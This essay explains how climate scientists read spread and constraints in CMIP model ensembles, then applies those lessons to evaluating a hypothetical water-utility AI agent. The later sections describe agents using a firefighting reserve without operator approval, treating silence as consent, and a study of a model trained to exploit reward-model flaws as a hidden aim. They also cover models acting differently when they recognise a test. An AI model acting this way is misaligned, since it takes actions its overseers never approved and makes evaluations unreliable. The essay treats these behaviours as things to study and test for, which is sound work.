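*Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla et al., 2025) describes CMIP as an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning a collection of the simulations that happened to be available. Its models were not picked at random, as pollsters pick people so that the differences within the sample resemble those in the population. CMIP includes more than 84 climate models from at least 43 institutes. Some institutes have decades of experience, while others run adapted versions of someone else's model.

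Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, add that most centers submit only the version they consider best, so the ensemble is a set of best guesses. Nobody has tried to include the most extreme climate model that the evidence allows. The spread also depends on which models are included. Uncertainty should grow with the amount of warming, but in CMIP3 the range of warming in 2100 looked wider under two lower-emission scenarios than under a high-emission one, only because fewer climate models had run the high-emission scenario.

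Many ensemble members also share components. American, Canadian, British and Norwegian climate models, for example, all use the same method of calculating how radiation passes through clouds, according to Katzenberger and colleagues. How much this matters depends on the question. The IPCC's 2021 report describes a test on CMIP5 that gave less weight to climate models with a shared component. The range of global warming hardly changed, but the apparent agreement about future El Niño events changed substantially.

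An error that all the members share has no effect on the spread. If every climate model leaves out a process that would add 0.5°C, every result is 0.5°C too low and the differences between them stay the same. The spread can also be too wide, for example if some members have serious faults of their own that better use of observations would have removed.

### Truth plus error, or one more member

To draw conclusions about the real climate from an ensemble, scientists have to assume something about how the two are related. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019) describes two common assumptions.

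Under "truth plus error", each result is the real value plus an error that belongs to that climate model alone:

result = real value + the model's own error

If each model's result is the real climate plus an independent error, the errors tend to cancel in the average, as they do when someone measures a table many times. Under the "exchangeable" assumption, the real climate is like one more member of the ensemble. It may be as far from the average as any other member, so averaging doesn't bring the estimate closer to it.

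Suppose 25 climate models give an average warming of 3.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.8°C. For truth plus error, the uncertainty is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of models:

0.8 ÷ √25 = 0.16°C

If the real climate is one more member, the uncertainty combines the full spread with the small uncertainty in the average:

0.8 × √(1 + 1/25) ≈ 0.82°C

If we take two standard deviations on each side, the same 25 results give a range of either 2.7 to 3.3°C or 1.4 to 4.6°C. With 100 climate models and the same standard deviation among their results, the uncertainty behind the first range would halve to 0.08°C, while the uncertainty behind the second would barely change.

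The truth-plus-error view therefore implies that scientists could learn the future climate as precisely as they liked by building more climate models of the same kind. Sansom and colleagues reject this because all climate models share some errors. Knutti and colleagues measured the effect of shared errors for today's temperatures. As they averaged more models, the typical local error fell quickly up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. With 22 models, it was two to three times as large as it would have been if the errors were independent. Knutti and colleagues estimate that about half of the typical error would remain even with an infinite number of models.

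An average correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors would produce roughly that pattern. If errors in projected warming were correlated to the same degree, the uncertainty in the example would be about 0.49°C instead of 0.16°C. This is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the errors in warming that hasn't happened.

The exchangeable assumption is more cautious, but it treats the Earth as if it were another model in the ensemble. Climate models represent clouds with approximate formulas, and the Earth includes processes that every model leaves out. The Earth may therefore lie further from the ensemble average than the models lie from one another.

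### How far to widen the spread

Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, treat climate models as correlated samples from the distribution of possible future climates. If r is the correlation between any two of them, then:

estimated variance = variance of the ensemble ÷ (1 − r)

The part of each result that all the members share adds nothing to the differences between them, so the ensemble's variance is only a fraction 1 − r of the true variance. With r at 0.5, the true variance is twice the ensemble's. Jewson and Hawkins applied the formula to UK temperatures from 15 climate models with r at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and they remark that the right value might even be 0.99. With r at 0.99, the 0.8°C in the example would become 8°C.

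They consider it effectively impossible to estimate r at present, and admit that they have replaced an arbitrary widening with an arbitrary correlation. As a way to try estimating it, they suggest that each center tune its climate model only to data up to 1980, forecast the following years, and repeat the exercise with later cutoffs. Scientists could then see how often the forecasts were wrong together. However, this would produce only a handful of forecasts, none reaching far ahead.

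*Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles* (Rougier, Goldstein and House, 2013) gives a statistical framework for relating an ensemble's spread to uncertainty about the real climate. As Sansom and colleagues explain it, the framework separates the differences among climate models from the difference between the real climate and a "representative" climate model at the center of the ensemble. To allow for errors common to all the members, it multiplies the spread by a factor of at least 1. Rougier and colleagues suggest 1.2 for surface temperature. Scientists have to choose this factor beforehand because they have no future observations from which to calculate it.

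The IPCC uses a simpler convention. By default, it assigns a probability of only about 66%, which it calls "likely", to the range that contains the middle 90% of climate models. For a bell-shaped distribution, this multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.7. The table applies each approach to the 25 climate models.

| Assumption | Calculation | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
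| Truth plus independent error | 0.8 ÷ √25 | 0.16°C |
| One more member | 0.8 × √(1 + 1/25) | 0.82°C |
| Rougier and colleagues, factor of 1.2 | 0.8 × √(1.2² + 1/25) | 0.97°C |
| Jewson and Hawkins, correlation of 0.5 | 0.8 ÷ √(1 − 0.5) | 1.13°C |
| IPCC convention | 0.8 × 1.645 ÷ 0.954 | 1.38°C |

The largest figure is more than eight times the smallest, even though every row starts from the same 25 results. Most of the difference comes from people's beliefs about errors that the ensemble can't reveal. Some widening seems clearly right, but the ensemble doesn't determine how much.

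### The climate models that ran hot

For several rounds of CMIP, the spread of climate sensitivities happened to match what other evidence suggested, so treating the spread as the uncertainty did little harm. The match ended with CMIP6, in which 18% of models had a sensitivity above 5°C and 27% exceeded the most sensitive model in CMIP5, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022).

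These climate models weren't obviously bad. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* points out that their developers considered them at least as good as the previous versions, and they did well on a range of standard measures. RealClimate also objected to saying that CMIP6 as a whole "runs hot", because only some of its members do. The average sensitivity means little, since it depends on a somewhat arbitrary selection of climate models that was still growing.

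The evidence against the hot models came from outside the ensemble. As a group, they reproduced past warming poorly. Those that scientists tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly, and CESM2 did the same with the Eocene. A study cited in *Increased risk of near term global warming* used observed warming to estimate a climate sensitivity of around 2.5°C, with considerable uncertainty. The IPCC combined several kinds of evidence and judged that the sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4°C.

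Earlier IPCC reports had mostly weighted every climate model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". For global temperature, the 2021 report instead averaged the results of three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit observed warming. It then averaged that result with the output of an emulator, a very simple climate model set to match the assessed range of climate sensitivity. For quantities that don't follow global temperature closely, such as rainfall over land and atmospheric circulation, the IPCC lacked solid evidence for narrowing the range, so it kept the CMIP6 projections and added expert judgment.

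The change lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C compared with the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario. Measured from 2015–2020, that is 15% to 29% less warming. However, the IPCC attributes only about half of the increase in projected warming since CMIP5 to higher model sensitivities, and the other half to stronger forcing in scenarios that were supposed to be comparable.

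The IPCC's method was of little use to someone studying floods in one river basin, who needs daily rainfall from actual climate models. Hausfather and colleagues therefore proposed a simple screening rule in *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in the journal Nature. The rule uses the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for 70 years. Researchers keep only the climate models whose value lies between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the range the IPCC considers likely.

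The rule discards 40% of the CMIP6 models, including some that warm too little. The average of the rest closely matches the IPCC's projections, so the rule lowers the projected warming in 2100 by about the same 0.2 to 0.7°C. Screening by climate sensitivity, with limits of 2.5 and 4°C, gives a similar result but discards 60% of the models.

This is a sensible way to correct the average, and unlike the IPCC's method it also gives regional results. But the spread of the remaining models can't represent the whole uncertainty. A "likely" range leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the real value lies outside it, and the rule removes every climate model that could show what would happen in that case.

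There are less drastic methods. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* searched for a way to weight 16 CMIP6 models so that their combined sensitivities fit the IPCC's range, so nobody had to reject a model simply for lying outside it. Researchers can also compare climate models at 2°C of warming, whatever year each model reaches it. A hot model gets there sooner, but its rainfall at 2°C may be as realistic as any other's. This separates the speed of warming from its effects at a given temperature, although the speed can influence those effects too.

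### Reasons to keep the outliers

Hausfather and colleagues advise scientists to use the screened models for likely outcomes and keep the hot ones for severe risks. Carbon Brief puts the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%, which is too high to ignore when planning a flood barrier or a city's water supply. CLEX (2021), a briefing from an Australian research center, counted 17 climate models with sensitivities above the likely range from an earlier review of the evidence. All 17 fell within a broader range, up to 5.7°C, which allowed for different judgments about that evidence.

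That 18% of climate models exceed 5°C, however, doesn't mean there is an 18% chance that the Earth does. A planner can use one of these hot models to find out what such a world would be like, then use other evidence to estimate how likely that world is.

A climate model can also be wrong about global warming and useful for something else. In *Regional impacts poorly constrained by climate sensitivity*, Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues (2024) found that changes in the conditions that drive floods, droughts and wildfires were generally not correlated with climate sensitivity across CMIP6 models. Selecting models by sensitivity alone could therefore exclude some of the worst regional outcomes without good reason. In the Met Office's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models*, Swaminathan warns that this could mean ignoring serious, realistic outcomes. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein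 and colleagues (2022) had already objected to the proposal in Nature, in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Carbon Brief concedes that the severity of many impacts, such as drought in the southwestern United States, doesn't follow sensitivity. The remaining dispute is mostly about what a busy researcher should do by default. For quantities that closely follow global temperature, such as heat extremes, screening seems the better default. For drought or flooding in a particular region, Swaminathan and colleagues have the stronger case.

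### Equal scores can hide different conduct

Climate models with very different sensitivities can match the same 20th-century climate record, and something similar happens in AI. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of AI model several times, changing little more than the random seed, a number that sets the arbitrary starting point of training. The versions scored almost the same on standard tests but differed on stress tests, which used harder or less familiar inputs. The same pattern appeared in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing, among other areas.

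They called the problem underspecification. Several solutions fit the training data and do well on the standard test, and which one a training run reaches depends on chance. A developer who trains only one version can't see this, because its score would look the same with any of those solutions.

Those AI models were much smaller than today's and didn't act as agents. Later experiments show similar hidden differences between language models and between ways of deploying them. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o were about equally bad at helping users check answers, but a prompt asking for such help improved only Claude. In Paliskara and colleagues' simulated clinic, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents did almost as well as a single agent when all the information arrived at once, but fell far behind when it arrived in pieces.

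These experiments show that two systems can look interchangeable in one condition and behave differently in another. An evaluator who had seen only the easier condition at the clinic would have had little reason to expect the difference. The experiments didn't retrain one AI model from different seeds, so they don't show how much of an agent's behavior depends on chance in training.

### What each AI ensemble can reveal

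Repeated runs of one drill show how much the agent's behavior varies by chance. The truth-plus-error assumption is right here, because the agent breaches at some rate in that drill and each run samples that rate. If the runs are independent, the engineer can estimate the rate as precisely as the budget allows. Too few runs can mislead badly, as in climate science. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a study in which groups of two or three simulations showed warming after a volcanic eruption, although the real effect is cooling.

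A narrow spread among runs of one model doesn't mean the real outcome is known precisely. The IPCC reports that in 50 runs of a Canadian climate model, the global temperature in a given year varied by slightly less than 0.4°C. Across different climate models, the projected warming by the end of the century under a middle scenario ranged from 1.4 to 3.0°C. Someone who had only the Canadian runs would have seen little of that uncertainty.

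Suppose the engineer writes 25 drought drills and runs each one often enough to make chance unimportant. The average breach rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points between drills. The uncertainty is 0.08 points for the average of all drills of this kind, but 0.41 points for one further drill. The city will face one drought, so the larger figure applies. Using it still assumes that the real drought resembles the drills as closely as they resemble one another. If it doesn't, there is no established factor, like the 1.2 for surface temperature, to correct the figure.

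Retraining an agent can reveal which parts of its behavior the usual tests don't determine. Suppose the developer trains five versions from different random seeds. All five break a rule on about 0.1% of ordinary days, but in a drought drill their rates are 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 4% and 9%. The ordinary test doesn't distinguish the safe versions from the dangerous ones. The utility could buy the version with the 0.2% rate, and the drill would be direct evidence about that version. But it should still worry that versions with similar results in the drill would behave differently in another kind of drought.

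Normally only the developer can run this experiment, and it would be expensive for a large AI model. Cheaper variants, such as repeating only the last stage of training, would miss differences that arise earlier. A very small set of versions also tends to look too uniform. Knutti and colleagues note that the standard deviation of two results underestimates the real spread by about 20% on average, and that of five results by about 6%.

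Like CMIP, an ensemble of AI models from different companies contains whatever models their developers chose to make available. A wide spread in their responses to the drought drill would show that the choice of supplier matters, while a narrow spread might reflect similar training.

Having different graders read the same log shows how much the verdict depends on the grader. When the rule is clear, they are all judging the same recorded events, so each score can at first be treated as the truth plus an error. But the graders' errors are correlated. Kohli's nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Averaging nine scores with errors that similar would reduce the random error by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 if the errors were independent. When graders disagree about whether silence counts as approval, the spread may reflect an unclear rule rather than any error.

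In each case, the spread covers only what the evaluator varied. If every drill has an operator who answers within five minutes, all the agents may leave the firefighting reserve alone, and the spread will be zero. That is weak evidence of safety, because no drill made the rule hard to follow. A narrow spread can mislead even a large field. The standard deviation of climate sensitivities was 0.69°C in CMIP3, slightly less than in the two rounds before it, but the later CMIP6 included "hot" models with unusually high sensitivities.

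### When one evaluation gives an alarming result

Suppose the utility tests its agent in four simulators built by different teams. Three give breach rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of drought days, and the fourth gives 6%. If the limit is 1%, the agent fails on the average (1.65%) but passes on the median (0.25%). The city can't tell from either number that one simulator found a serious problem and three did not.

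Discarding the fourth result just because it is far from the others would be a mistake. Climate scientists have done something like this. The IPCC's third assessment report left out two climate models because of their extreme warming, and one well-known weighting method gave less weight to any climate model far from the average. Katzenberger and colleagues describe an objection to this: climate models may cluster because they were developed from the same earlier models, so distance from the cluster isn't a sign of error. They think exclusion is most justified when a climate model is known to be deeply flawed.

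The screening rule for hot models has a better basis because it relies on evidence from outside the ensemble about how sensitive the real climate is. An AI evaluator has no comparable evidence about how often the agent is likely to break its rules in a record drought, so screening the simulators would amount to trusting the majority of them.

The alarming evaluation is harder to dismiss than a hot climate model because it tested the utility's own agent, which broke the rules in the fourth simulator if the grader read the logs correctly. A climate model that warms by 6°C only simulates the Earth, which may never warm that much. It is still uncertain whether the real drought would put the agent in a position similar to the one in the simulator.

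The engineer should therefore start by reading the logs. Perhaps the fourth simulator is the only one in which operators stop answering at night, and nearly all the breaches happen then. If such nights are rare in practice, 6% would be a poor estimate of the overall breach rate, but still a good reason to put a physical lock on the reserve valve or add a night operator. The engineer could also make operators stop answering at night in the other three simulators and see whether their breach rates rise. Like comparing climate models at 2°C of warming, this test separates how often a condition occurs from what happens when it does.

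The logs might instead show a fault in the simulator. For example, if it sometimes loses the operator's "yes" after sending it to the agent, the grader will count approved releases as breaches. The engineer should then repair the simulator and run the test again. The engineer should also check the three simulators that gave reassuring results, because a fault that hides breaches is at least as dangerous as one that produces false ones, and people are less likely to look for it when they got the result they wanted.

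## Inference from related measurements and known mechanisms

Nobody can measure the climate of 2100, but some things that scientists can measure today may be related to it. An emergent constraint uses such a relation to narrow a projection. Researchers look across an ensemble of climate models for a link between something observable now, X, and a future response, Y. They then measure X in the real world and use the link to estimate Y. Hall, Cox and colleagues, in *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, write the link as:

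Y = f(X) + ε

Here f is often a straight line and ε is a small leftover error. The link is "emergent" because no single climate model can reveal it.

Suppose five climate models simulate the river that fills the water utility's reservoirs. The numbers are invented.

| Climate model | Fall in flow in an unusually warm year (X) | Fall in flow by 2100 (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 12% |
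| C | 3% | 16% |
| D | 4% | 17% |
| E | 5% | 20% |

The best-fitting line is Y = 7.5 + 2.5X. If river records put X at 2%, the best estimate of Y is 12.5%. If that measurement has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, it adds 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 point of uncertainty to Y. The scatter around the line adds about 0.8, so the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 0.8²), or about 1.3 points. Two standard deviations on each side give a range of roughly 10% to 15%, half as wide as the ensemble's 10% to 20%.

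The calculation assumes that the real river lies on the same line as the simulated ones. Better river records would shrink the measurement error, but they wouldn't test that assumption.

### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer century

Snow reflects sunlight, so when it melts, the darker ground absorbs more heat and warms further. In 2006, climate models' estimates of the strength of this feedback differed by a factor of three. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, noticed that the same feedback occurs every spring. For each of 17 climate models, they calculated how much less sunlight the northern continents reflected per degree of warming, both from April to May and from the 20th century to the 22nd.

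The spring figure accounted for 92% of the variation in the long-term figure. The slope of the line was also close to one, so a model's spring value was nearly the same as its long-term value. Hall and Qu attribute this to snow responding so quickly to warming that it hardly matters whether the warming takes a month or a century.

They then compared the models' spring values with nearly 20 years of satellite data. Three models were very close to the observed range, while the feedback was too weak in eleven and too strong in three. The satellites measured reflected light in only one visible band, and researchers had to estimate the rest, so the observations may be less certain than they look. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite record overstated the spring change by a factor of two.

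Hall and colleagues report that the relation was equally strong in a newer ensemble, CMIP5, and Thackeray, Hall and colleagues found the same in CMIP6, in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (2021). A similar relation for sea ice also held, though it was slightly weaker. Yet the models' spring values for snow were about as far apart in CMIP6 as in CMIP5, because a few models still simulated snow badly even though the constraint had shown modelers what to fix.

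### Constraints on climate sensitivity

The many emergent constraints proposed for climate sensitivity have done much worse. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, retested 11 of them on CMIP6, which nobody had used to derive them. The constraints' ranges for climate sensitivity were on average 51% wider with CMIP6 than with CMIP5. Eight were statistically significant (p below 0.05) in CMIP5, and five were in CMIP6.

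The table gives four examples. A small p-value means that a correlation so strong would be unlikely if X and climate sensitivity were unrelated.

| What scientists observe | p-value in CMIP5 | p-value in CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | 0.003 | 0.54 |
| Error in simulated rain over the southeastern Pacific | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| Mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
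| Seasonal response of low clouds over subtropical oceans | 0.26 | below 0.0001 |

The low-cloud constraint improved, but it had looked much better in the CMIP5 models its inventors used than in the 26 that Schlund and colleagues could test. A relation that depends so much on the choice of models could easily mislead.

Some of the failures were probably luck. Climate models produce so many quantities that a search through 200 unrelated ones would turn up about ten with p below 0.05. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein examined 19 proposed constraints in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*. According to Schlund and colleagues, the paper found only four credible, and the others either had no plausible explanation or couldn't be tested by its method. Luck can't explain all the results, though, because only about one in 20 constraints would pass by chance, and five of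 the 11 passed in CMIP6.

The other likely reason is that the main source of disagreement among the models changed. In CMIP5, the models' sensitivities differed mostly because of low clouds over subtropical oceans, so a measurement related to those clouds could help predict sensitivity. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean explained part of the high sensitivities, and measurements of subtropical clouds provide little information about them. Schlund and colleagues conclude that such constraints are better understood as limits on the process they measure than on climate sensitivity as a whole.

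### Why a mechanism matters, and how it can still mislead

In Hall and Qu's snow constraint, X and Y are the same process on two timescales. Constraints on climate sensitivity differ mainly because sensitivity is the combined result of many processes, and X usually captures one of them. Hall and colleagues therefore treat a constraint as confirmed only to the extent that it has a plausible mechanism, researchers have shown that mechanism at work in the climate models, and the relation holds in a new ensemble of models.

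A good theory isn't always enough. The constraint based on year-to-year temperature variation came from a simple energy-balance calculation, in which a more sensitive climate also varies more:

climate sensitivity = √2 × (F ÷ σ) × Ψ

F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, Ψ measures the variation in temperature, and σ is the strength of weather's random push on the climate. Anyone who estimates sensitivity from Ψ alone has to assume that σ is unrelated to sensitivity. If one climate model has twice the sensitivity of another but half the σ, their temperatures vary equally and Ψ is the same for both.

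Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, found that this assumption held in CMIP5 and failed in CMIP6. When they included σ, the relation reappeared in both ensembles, but the real σ is too uncertain to use for estimating the Earth's sensitivity. The theory was still valuable because it gave them a list of assumptions to check. With only a correlation, they could have seen that it had failed but would have had little idea why.

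A worse problem arises when every climate model leaves out the same thing. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, illustrate this with two very simple climate models, one that treats the ocean as a single layer and another that adds a deep ocean beneath it. The researchers ran 50 versions of each, with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year for 140 years and then staying constant for another 140.

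In both sets, the warming after 70 years predicted the warming after 140. But it strongly predicted the warming after 280 years only in the single-layer set. A deep ocean goes on warming for centuries, and you can't tell from the first 70 years how much of that warming is still to come. Someone who had only the single-layer versions would find a strong relation and could correctly explain why it held in them. But the relation was strong because those models were too simple, so they would be wrong about a planet with a deep ocean.

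*Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful* (Nowack and Watson-Parris, 2024) argues that researchers should learn relations from past data and test them on data held back from the fitting, including climate models' simulated futures. These tests should expose many chance correlations, but they can't expose an error that all the models share. An ensemble's spread doesn't reveal such an error either.

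Constraints on the same quantity can also disagree. The original study of temperature variation estimated a climate sensitivity of 2.8 ± 0.6°C. Morgenstern's *Using historical temperature to constrain the climate sensitivity, the transient climate response* estimated 3.5 ± 0.4°C from the warming record, after excluding eight of 16 climate models in which the separate effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols didn't add up as expected. Each range is meant to have about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, but the two overlap by only 0.3°C, so at least one is probably too narrow or off-center.

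### Where physics supports a projection

The case for global warming rests on conservation of energy rather than on any of these correlations. If greenhouse gases reduce the heat escaping to space, the Earth gains heat until it is warm enough to restore the balance. The one-line climate model from the first section gives a rough estimate of the warming. Escaping heat is εσT⁴ (σ here is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant), which increases by 4εσT³ for each degree of warming. At 288 kelvin, that increase is about 3.3 watts per square meter. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square meter, so if nothing else changed, the warming would be 3.7 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.1°C.

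Warming also melts snow, adds water vapor to the air and shifts clouds, so the planet sheds less extra heat for each degree and warms more than it otherwise would. Climate models disagree about how much more, but the heat budget has to balance in all of them. This rule applies to an unprecedented climate as much as to today's, which is why it supports extrapolation so well.

Stainforth and colleagues note that even for global average temperature, simple energy-balance calculations may depend on assumptions about how ocean circulation will change. The support is weaker still for most other quantities, and Shepherd (2014) explains part of the reason. Greenhouse gases act directly on the heat balance, so temperature and humidity respond first. Regional rainfall also depends heavily on how winds and storms shift, which scientists understand less well.

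Physics has supported some regional projections, such as faster warming over land and in the Arctic. Shaw and Stevens (2025), in *The other climate crisis*, attribute this success to physical laws combined with an assumption that large and small scales are well separated. Shaw (2026), in *Predicting climate change*, warns that the assumptions behind these large-scale successes may not be enough for decisions about regional risk. She gives the example of humidity in the US Southwest, where predicted and observed trends differ. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science* adds that such discrepancies don't undermine the case for cutting emissions, since the link between greenhouse gases and global temperature rests on fundamental physics.

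A conservation law also applies to the water utility. If the city uses 100 million liters a day and only 70 million flow in, storage falls by 30 million a day. With 1,800 million liters stored above the firefighting reserve, the city will reach the reserve in 60 days. The engineer can trust this arithmetic in an unprecedented drought, as long as the inputs are right. She can use it to predict when the agent will have to decide about the reserve, but not what the agent will do.

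### From familiar tests to unfamiliar ones

AI researchers have found relations that closely resemble emergent constraints, though this comparison is an inference that the climate papers don't make. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared how well many image classifiers did on ordinary test data and on unfamiliar data, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. On many datasets the results fell close to a line, even though the classifiers differed in design, amount of training data and length of training. Someone who knew the line could estimate a new classifier's accuracy on the unfamiliar data from its score on the ordinary data.

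Drawing the line, however, requires correct labels for the unfamiliar data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate the line for neural networks without those labels. They measured how often pairs of classifiers gave the same answer, and found that when accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one.

Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 75% of unfamiliar ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of familiar images agree on 60% of unfamiliar ones. The line is then:

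unfamiliar = 1.5 × familiar − 60

A classifier that is right on 86% of familiar images should be right on about 69% of unfamiliar ones. (The actual method transforms the percentages before fitting the line.)

These relations fail on some data. Miller and colleagues found much weaker correlations for certain artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found cases in which classifiers that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this because of their choice of classifiers, much as the low-cloud constraint depended on the choice of climate models.

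Later work extended the method to language models with some success. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied versions of one pretrained AI model that researchers had trained further for a particular task. Agreement reliably followed the line only when the versions began that training with different random values in their final layer. Changing the order or selection of the training data wasn't enough. Checking against labels was the only way to learn which kind of variation would work.

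All of this concerns accuracy, which is a kind of ability, and there is much less reason to expect a line for conduct. For example, a line fitted to the other AI models in Srinivasan and colleagues' team experiments would have given a wrong prediction for Mythos Preview. Such a line is also no help when X barely varies, as with the five retrained agents that looked alike on ordinary days.

The utility would do better to look for a common situation that, like the snow, involves the same process as the rare one. For example, operators sometimes fail to answer an agent's routine requests, such as one to flush a pipe. The engineer could measure how often each of several agents goes ahead anyway, then check whether this predicts how often it uses the reserve without approval in simulated droughts. A plausible mechanism linking the two is a general habit of treating silence as permission.

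The engineer can also test the mechanism more directly than climate scientists usually can, by running drills that differ only in whether the operator answers. But a drought adds other influences, such as a hospital without water. If those matter more than the operator's silence, the relation could fail as the constraints on climate sensitivity did.

### Can interpretability supply the mechanism?

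Interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal workings. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept or a step in reasoning, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the output changes. If they could find out why an agent follows a rule, they would have a better basis for predicting what it will do in untested conditions.

Some evidence suggests that internal explanations can help. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the aim. Three teams found it, using internal analysis along with searches of the training data and tests of behavior. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data,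 did not find it.

The AI model also exploited flaws that its training hadn't rewarded it for exploiting, so someone who knew the aim could have predicted behavior beyond the training cases. The utility needs this kind of extrapolation. But the researchers had planted a single aim that explained a lot of the model's behavior, and an ordinary agent may have no such aim to find. The result also doesn't show how much the internal analysis contributed by itself.

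Developers have begun to use such methods before release. For its *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Anthropic looked for internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, suppressed them and repeated some of its behavioral tests. Misaligned behavior became more common in some cases, which is some evidence that the ordinary results were too favorable. The method is useful because a developer can't otherwise be sure that the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

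It still doesn't measure conduct in real use. Suppressing a pattern may change other things besides suspicion, and the scenarios were still written for a test. Internal evidence can also be ambiguous, as it was when researchers tried to tell scheming from sycophancy.

Suppose the utility's agent acts without approval in 50 of 1,000 cases where an operator doesn't answer a routine request. Researchers find an internal pattern that seems to represent silence as consent, and when they suppress it, the number falls to five. This is good evidence that the pattern causes most of the unapproved actions. The remaining five have some other cause, perhaps a tendency to break rules to help people in danger. That tendency has little effect in an ordinary summer, but it could cause most of the unapproved actions in a drought that leaves a hospital without water. An evaluator who monitored only the first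 pattern might see nothing unusual while the agent drained the reserve.

A finding like this is closer to a cloud formula than to the conservation of energy, because it describes how one AI model works in the conditions researchers examined, and further training could change it. No known law requires an AI model to keep using the same internal process when its situation changes. Interpretability can still make a projection more credible if the same explanation keeps predicting the model's behavior in new and harsher drills. It can also reveal a danger that no drill has produced, and the engineer could then write a drill to test for it.

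For now, the utility's most dependable mechanism is a physical lock on the reserve valve, outside the AI model. The engineer would then need to know how often a tired operator would unlock it at the agent's request.

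## Stating confidence when the evidence is incomplete

By now the utility's engineer might have results from drought drills and a supervised summer, along with some findings about the agent's internal workings. This evidence doesn't show for certain what the agent will do in a record drought, but the city council still has to decide whether to switch it on, so the engineer has to tell the council how sure she is. Climate scientists face a similar problem when they advise planners, and they disagree about how to solve it.

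### Four ways to report the same evidence

Suppose the council asks how far the flow into its reservoirs will fall by 2100. With invented numbers, the engineer could answer in at least four ways:

- A probability distribution gives a probability for every outcome. She might report a 10% chance that the fall is below 8%, a 50% chance that it is below 13% and a 90% chance that it is below 20%.
- A range gives only the ends, such as 8% to 20%. It means little unless she adds how likely the real value is to lie inside, which here is 80%.
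- A list of possibilities names outcomes that nobody can rule out. The flow might not fall at all, for example, or it might fall by 30%.
- A likelihood with a separate judgment of confidence might read: "The flow will likely fall by 8% to 20% (medium confidence)."

The list is the easiest to defend, but a council choosing the size of a new reservoir can't tell from it whether to plan for 10% or 30%. If its probabilities were right, the distribution would help the council much more.

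The IPCC states likelihood and confidence separately. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Confidence is not a probability. It has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount and quality of the evidence and how well the evidence agrees. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2 and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end.

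If "very likely" already takes account of everything the scientists know, the confidence level seems redundant, and if it doesn't, a planner can't know what odds to use. One sensible reading is that confidence shows how easily new evidence could change the probability. An engineer who has seen an agent fail 500 of 1,000 drills would give it a 50% chance of failing the next one. She might give the same odds for an agent she knows nothing about, but ten more drills could greatly change her estimate for the unfamiliar agent and would hardly affect her estimate for the first. A council that knows an estimate could easily change can put off a hard-to-reverse decision or pay for more tests.

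### The UK's local probabilities

In 2009, UK climate scientists released projections, known as UKCP09, that gave planners full probability distributions. They covered the years to 2100 in squares 25 kilometers wide, small enough to separate London from Oxford, and included quantities as specific as the temperature of the hottest day of summer. Under medium emissions, the central estimate was that summer rainfall in central London would fall by 20% to 30%.

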